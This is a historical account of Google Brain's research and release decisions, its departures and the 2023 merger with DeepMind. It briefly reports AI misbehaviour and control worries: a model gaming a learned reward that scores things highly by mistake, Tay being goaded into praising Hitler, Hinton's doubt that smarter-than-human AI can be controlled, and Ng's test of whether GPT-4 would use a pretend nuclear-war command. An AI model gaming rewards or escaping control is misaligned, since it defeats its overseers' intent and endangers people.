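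By 2018 there were dozens of papers on defences against adversarial examples, many of which presented these examples as a security threat. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected that these papers rarely described a realistic attacker. Four of the five authors, including Goodfellow, worked at Google Brain. The group looked for a real system that someone could attack only with changes nobody would notice, and found no compelling case. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. People who stream a boxing match illegally can crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, because their viewers won't mind. Other researchers had also shown that 18 of the defences were weaker than first reported, even against tiny changes.

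This is a strong objection to much of the security research, but it does not change the original finding that a network can score very well on ordinary test images and still fail on images that look the same to people. Amodei and colleagues had also described a case with no attacker. If a neural network calculates the reward, training will push the system toward anything that network scores highly, including what it scores highly by mistake.

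### Looking inside the network

Olah's work at Google also involved adjusting images while leaving the network alone, but his aim was to find out what the network had learned. In *Inceptionism* (2015), Mordvintsev, Olah (then an intern) and Tyka started with random noise and changed it step by step until a network classified it as, for example, a banana. This worked poorly until they required neighbouring pixels to be related, as they are in photographs. When they used one network to generate images of dumbbells, the images included muscular arms. The network seemed to treat the arm as part of the dumbbell, perhaps because it had never seen a dumbbell that nobody was holding. Tests on similar photographs could easily miss this mistake. Google released the code as DeepDream, which became popular with artists.

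Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes the next step, pictures of what individual neurons (units) detect in an image network called GoogLeNet. Early layers detect edges, and later ones detect textures, patterns and parts of objects. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) then connected these neurons to the network's answers. To estimate how much a neuron contributed to an answer, the method multiplies the neuron's activity a by the rate at which more activity would raise the answer's score y:

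contribution ≈ a × ∂y/∂a

If a neuron that detects floppy ears has an activity of 3, and each extra unit of activity would add 0.2 to the score for "Labrador retriever", the neuron's estimated contribution to that score is 0.6. In a Google blog post, "The Building Blocks of Interpretability", Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) compared the approach to an MRI scan. They wrote that before this, a researcher might learn only that "neuron 538 fired a little bit".

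The estimate assumes that the score rises in a straight line, which is often untrue of a deep network. The researchers chose GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, so other networks may be harder to interpret. Szegedy and colleagues had also found in 2013 that random combinations of neurons seemed to detect things as meaningful as single neurons did, which suggests that the single neuron may be the wrong thing to study. The 2018 article partly addresses this by grouping neurons that are active together, though it needs new groups for each image.

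A more common form of explanation is the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered most to an answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether these maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. This destroys what the network learned, so a map that explains its decisions should change a great deal. The maps from two popular methods, Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, barely changed.

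In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised the wrong labels but could only guess on new images, yet Guided Backprop still highlighted most of each digit. They compared the failing methods to edge detectors, which pick out the outlines of objects without any training. A map of these outlines looks like a sensible explanation because a person would look there too. Plain gradients and ordinary GradCAM passed both tests.

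*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a later version of the test that uses images combining several objects. Guided Backprop passes this version, so the original result may depend partly on the choice of images. Researchers still use the original test, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Passing it shows that a map depends on the network's parameters, which is necessary for a good explanation but far from sufficient.

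### Safety work within the group

The 2018 papers on adversarial attacks and saliency maps were written mostly by Google Brain researchers, and Gilmer and Goodfellow contributed to both. Olah was still at Brain in March 2018. He later continued his interpretability research at OpenAI, where his team published *Zoom In*, and he and Amodei eventually moved to Anthropic. The two earlier papers on adversarial examples list Google affiliations but do not mention Brain, so they are weaker evidence of the group's own work. "Concrete Problems" thanks the Brain team for a supportive environment and for encouraging publication.

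Safety research at Brain thus continued for at least two years after "Concrete Problems", and Brain's researchers could publish criticism of popular methods, including their own. These bylines and acknowledgements do not show whether Brain had a separate safety team, how much of its budget went to safety, or whether Google had to consult these researchers before releasing a product.

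## Publication and release decisions, departures and the 2023 merger

Brain's researchers were largely free to choose what they studied, but Google decided which papers they could publish and which of their models the public could use. From 2020 on, both kinds of decision led to public disputes and departures.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" dispute

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" with the linguist Emily Bender and others. They argued that developers were building ever larger language models without weighing the risks.

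"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warned about the energy used to develop large language models. It cited an earlier estimate that a single automated search for a better Transformer design had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person accounts for about 5 tonnes a year. The paper also warned about prejudice in the training text. GPT-2, for example, was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and American Reddit users were mostly young men. Nobody could read or properly document collections of this size, so nobody knew what the models were learning from them.

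"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" takes its title from a third argument, that a language model strings words together by probability ("stochastic" means random) without reference to what they mean. Readers find meaning in fluent text anyway and may trust it too much. The paper cites the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested in 2017 after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

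In November 2020 Megan Kacholia, a vice president at Brain, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google did not meet her conditions she would agree on a date to leave. She also complained about the company in an email to colleagues. Google then told her that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, Gebru said Google had fired her for refusing to retract the paper and for the email, while Google denied firing her and called the research insufficiently rigorous. The two sides mostly agree on what happened, but calling it a resignation leaves out Google's decision to end her employment at once, when she had only offered to leave later and under certain conditions.

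Dean told staff that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He had a point about energy. In 2021 he and other researchers calculated that the 284-tonne estimate was 88 times too high for the search Google had actually run. But the estimate came from other researchers' published work, and Gebru and her co-authors could have corrected it without withdrawing the paper. In December 2020 Reuters reported that Google had added a review for "sensitive topics" that year, and had asked researchers not to cast its technology in a negative light in at least three papers. Brain's researchers had criticised popular methods freely in 2018, but Gebru was criticising a technology that Google was building into its products.

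Nearly 7,000 Google employees and outside supporters signed a letter accusing the company of research censorship. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell, who had used a script to search her emails for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said she had broken its rules by moving files outside the company. Samy Bengio, Gebru's manager, had not known in advance that Gebru would lose her job, and he publicly supported both women. He resigned that April, citing personal growth, though people familiar with his thinking told Reuters that the turmoil had played a part.

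In early 2023, Google restricted publication more broadly, this time because of competition. Dean told staff that Google would turn its AI discoveries into products before sharing them, and that relevant papers would need additional approval. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* reports that some researchers feared rivals would publish first, or that Google would use the rule to bury papers like Gebru's. Others accepted the rule, since Google had been losing many of its best researchers to start-ups.

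### Meena, LaMDA and Imagen

Meena, a chatbot, began around 2018 as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube. Google described it in a January 2020 paper. The model had 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. Human judges marked whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation, but not whether it was true or harmless. A reply such as "That's nice" makes sense almost anywhere but is not specific. Meena averaged 79% across the two measures, and people averaged 86%.

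The Meena team wanted at least a limited release, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, then a product manager on the project, told reporters that Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. Pichai, Google's chief executive, had published the principles in 2018, around the time of an employee revolt over a military drone contract. Some employees also remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had goaded into praising Hitler in 2016.

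Shazeer joined De Freitas, and the team enlarged the chatbot and renamed it LaMDA. The largest version had 137 billion parameters. LaMDA generated several possible replies, discarded those it rated unsafe and chose the best of the rest. In May 2021 Pichai showed recorded conversations in which LaMDA answered as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. Fox Business reports that De Freitas and Shazeer asked Google to give outside researchers access, to build LaMDA into Google Assistant and later to offer a public demonstration. The Assistant team experimented with it, but executives would not approve a public demo. From August 2022 Google let small groups try narrow versions, including one that could talk only about dogs.

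In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, published conversations with LaMDA and claimed it was sentient. Google said his concerns lacked merit and fired him for breaking its employment and data-security policies. He later said Google had considered releasing a version of LaMDA that May, but dropped the idea when his conclusions caused controversy inside the company.

Brain announced Imagen, which makes pictures from written descriptions, in May 2022. A language model turns the description into numbers, which guide a second network as it gradually removes random noise to produce a small image. Two more networks enlarge the image to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Brain published the method but no code or demo, because its researchers feared misuse and knew that part of the training data, the web collection LAION-400M, contained pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Their tests had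 also found a bias towards lighter skin and towards Western gender stereotypes about jobs.

OpenAI had given selected users access to a similar system, DALL-E 2, the month before. In August 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion for anyone to download. Withholding Imagen therefore kept Google from being associated with harmful images, but did little to limit public access to such tools.

### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

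There is good evidence that the safety worries were sincere. Google's leaders refused to release Meena when no rival chatbot threatened its search engine, and they withheld Imagen, which posed no obvious threat to search. The worries also had a basis in fact, as Fox Business reports that tools built on LaMDA sometimes recommended fictional restaurants.

The commercial explanation rests partly on what current and former employees told the same reporters. They said executives feared for Google's reputation and for search advertising, which brought in most of the nearly $283 billion in revenue that Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported for 2022. Fortune's *Inside Google's scramble to reinvent its $160 billion search business* puts the search business at $160 billion. A chatbot that answers a question directly gives users less reason to click on links, including paid ones. Microsoft had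 less to lose, and Fortune (2023) noted that Microsoft could use OpenAI's models to improve the workplace software it sells, while the benefits for Google were less clear. In December 2022 Dean told employees that Google had to be more conservative than a small start-up because wrong answers carried more reputational risk for Google.

That last reason partly supports both explanations, because a false medical answer harms the reader as well as the company. The timing of Google's change of mind is more informative. It announced its chatbot Bard less than ten weeks after ChatGPT came out, while its models were still inventing answers. Google said it often reassesses the conditions for a release, and that it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. LaMDA had improved since 2020, which explains some of the change. But *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain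 research* (Alba and Love, 2023) reports that workers told Bloomberg Google was now compromising on misinformation and other harms to catch up. The safety concerns were probably sincere, but they seem to have prevailed only while Google had little to lose by waiting.

### Where Brain's researchers went

Sutskever left in December 2015 to co-found OpenAI. The announcement he signed said the new organisation wanted AI to benefit humanity and did not want to be constrained by a need for profit. Amodei followed in mid-2016, soon after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared, and Olah followed in 2018.

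Amodei, Olah and Tom Brown were among the founders of Anthropic in 2021. Brown had worked on adversarial examples at Brain between two periods at OpenAI. Amodei has said that the founders who left OpenAI believed models would keep getting more capable as they were made larger, but that size alone would not make them safe.

All eight authors of the Transformer paper eventually left Google, seven of them for companies they helped to found.

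| Author | Next company |
|---|---|
| Illia Polosukhin | NEAR (2017), at first an AI company and later a blockchain |
| Aidan Gomez | Cohere (2019), language models for businesses |
| Łukasz Kaiser | OpenAI (joined 2021) |
| Jakob Uszkoreit | Inceptive (2021), design of RNA medicines |
| Noam Shazeer | Character.AI (2021), chatbots that play characters |
| Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar | Adept (2022), then Essential AI (2023) |
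| Llion Jones | Sakana AI (2023), an AI laboratory in Tokyo |

Jones, the last to leave, said that bureaucracy had made it hard to get anything done. Shazeer and De Freitas left together in late 2021. Pichai had personally asked them to stay but would not promise to release LaMDA. Shazeer later said they had decided they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to bring Shazeer back, along with key colleagues and Character.AI's technology (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI Hires Google Gemini AI Guru*). He became a leader of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, then left for OpenAI in June 2026.

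### Hinton and Ng on extinction

Hinton announced his resignation on May 1, 2023, at age 75. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, and that Google had acted very responsibly.

Hinton had thought machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away, but he changed his mind, partly because of how digital networks learn. Thousands of copies of one network can each study different data and then share their parameter changes, so every copy gains what any of them has learned. People can only pass on knowledge slowly, through language. Hinton doubted that people could reliably control systems that learned this way if those systems became more intelligent than people. In December 2024 he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%.

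Ng, a co-founder of Brain, disagreed with Hinton. In 2015 he compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2023 he wrote that he couldn't see how AI would cause extinction, and that it would help against more familiar threats such as pandemics. He also tested GPT-4 by giving it a pretend command for starting a nuclear war, then asking it to cut carbon emissions and pointing out that people cause them. GPT-4 never used the command. This is some evidence about how GPT-4 behaves, but Hinton's argument is about systems more capable than people.

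That October, Ng accused some large technology companies of promoting fear of extinction to win rules that would hurt their open-source competitors. Hinton replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. His reply is a good defense of his own motives, but a company could still exploit a fear that other people sincerely hold. The two disagree mainly about the burden of proof. Ng wants a specific account of how AI could kill everyone, while Hinton thinks people should not expect to predict how something more intelligent than they are would act.

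### The merger with DeepMind

DeepMind had spent years seeking more independence from Google, but negotiations failed in 2021. Google employees usually saw DeepMind as a place for ideas that might have no direct use in products, according to Alba and Love. By 2022, though, both DeepMind and Google Brain were building large language models, and DeepMind had its own chatbot, Sparrow.

The drawback of this overlap is clearest in the use of computing power. In March 2022 DeepMind researchers found that, for a fixed amount of computation, a language model does best with about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of training text per parameter. A few days later Google presented PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and had trained on 780 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per parameter. Training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations, so the same computation could have trained a model with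 about 145 billion parameters on 2.9 trillion tokens. The DeepMind formula predicts that this smaller model would have performed better, and it would also have been cheaper to run. DeepMind's result came too late for PaLM's training, but a single laboratory would have had a better chance of settling the question before training began.

Dean came to a similar view. In *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, a 2026 conversation transcribed by The Transcript Desk, he recalled a half-page memo in which he called it silly to split Google's ideas and computing power between teams that barely collaborated. Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, later gave the same reason, saying it was "getting complicated having two groups", especially given the computing power required (Fortune, 2026).

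These reasons existed before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, but the release made them urgent. Fortune (2023) relayed reports of a "code red" at Google, an internal alarm over the threat to its search engine. Pichai later denied declaring one, according to *Google is now the best at AI*. Google announced Bard, which ran on LaMDA, on February 6, 2023.

Bard's first advertisement wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. The Very Large Telescope in Chile had taken one in 2004. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value on February 8, when the error became widely known. Employees were still questioning Bard's purpose in March, and the head of the project told them it was a collaborative AI service and "not search" (Mollman, 2023, *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*).

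Google announced the merger on April 20, 2023. In *Google DeepMind*, their message to staff, Pichai and Hassabis gave two reasons for it: a single team with Google's computing power would make faster progress, and it would build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". They explained the first reason better than the second. The message describes no new safety procedure, and research on responsible AI stayed in Google Research, outside the merged laboratory.

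Hassabis, who had led DeepMind, became chief executive of the combined group, Google DeepMind. Dean became Google's chief scientist, reporting to Pichai, and his first big project was the set of models that became Gemini. The message called the chief scientist post an "elevated role", but two people familiar with the change told Alba and Love that Dean was moving out of management and would no longer oversee large teams.

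### The changes of August 2026

Both men gave up these roles on August 5, 2026. Hassabis became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over as its head with the title of senior vice president. Kavukcuoglu had been at DeepMind for 13 years and had started its deep learning team. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, written with Pichai, Hassabis explained that he wanted to leave daily operations to concentrate on the wider consequences of artificial general intelligence, which he felt was "close at hand".

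Dean left Google after 27 years to start Discovery Loop, which builds AI for research in machine learning, science and engineering. In his message, Pichai named one co-founder, Sanjay Ghemawat, a senior Google engineer. According to *Google DeepMind shakeup* (Constantin, 2026), the company's website also listed Quoc Le, Brain's first intern, and Oriol Vinyals, who joined Brain in 2013 and helped lead Gemini.

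A Google spokesperson said the two moves were unconnected. Google was under pressure at the time because Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late and several leading researchers had gone to competitors, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026) reported that Alphabet's shares fell more than 4% that day. Google nevertheless invested in Dean's company, Discovery Loop. By December, it had 43 staff and had raised $1.2 billion from investors including Alphabet and Hinton, according to Dean's *Our Seed Round* (2026).
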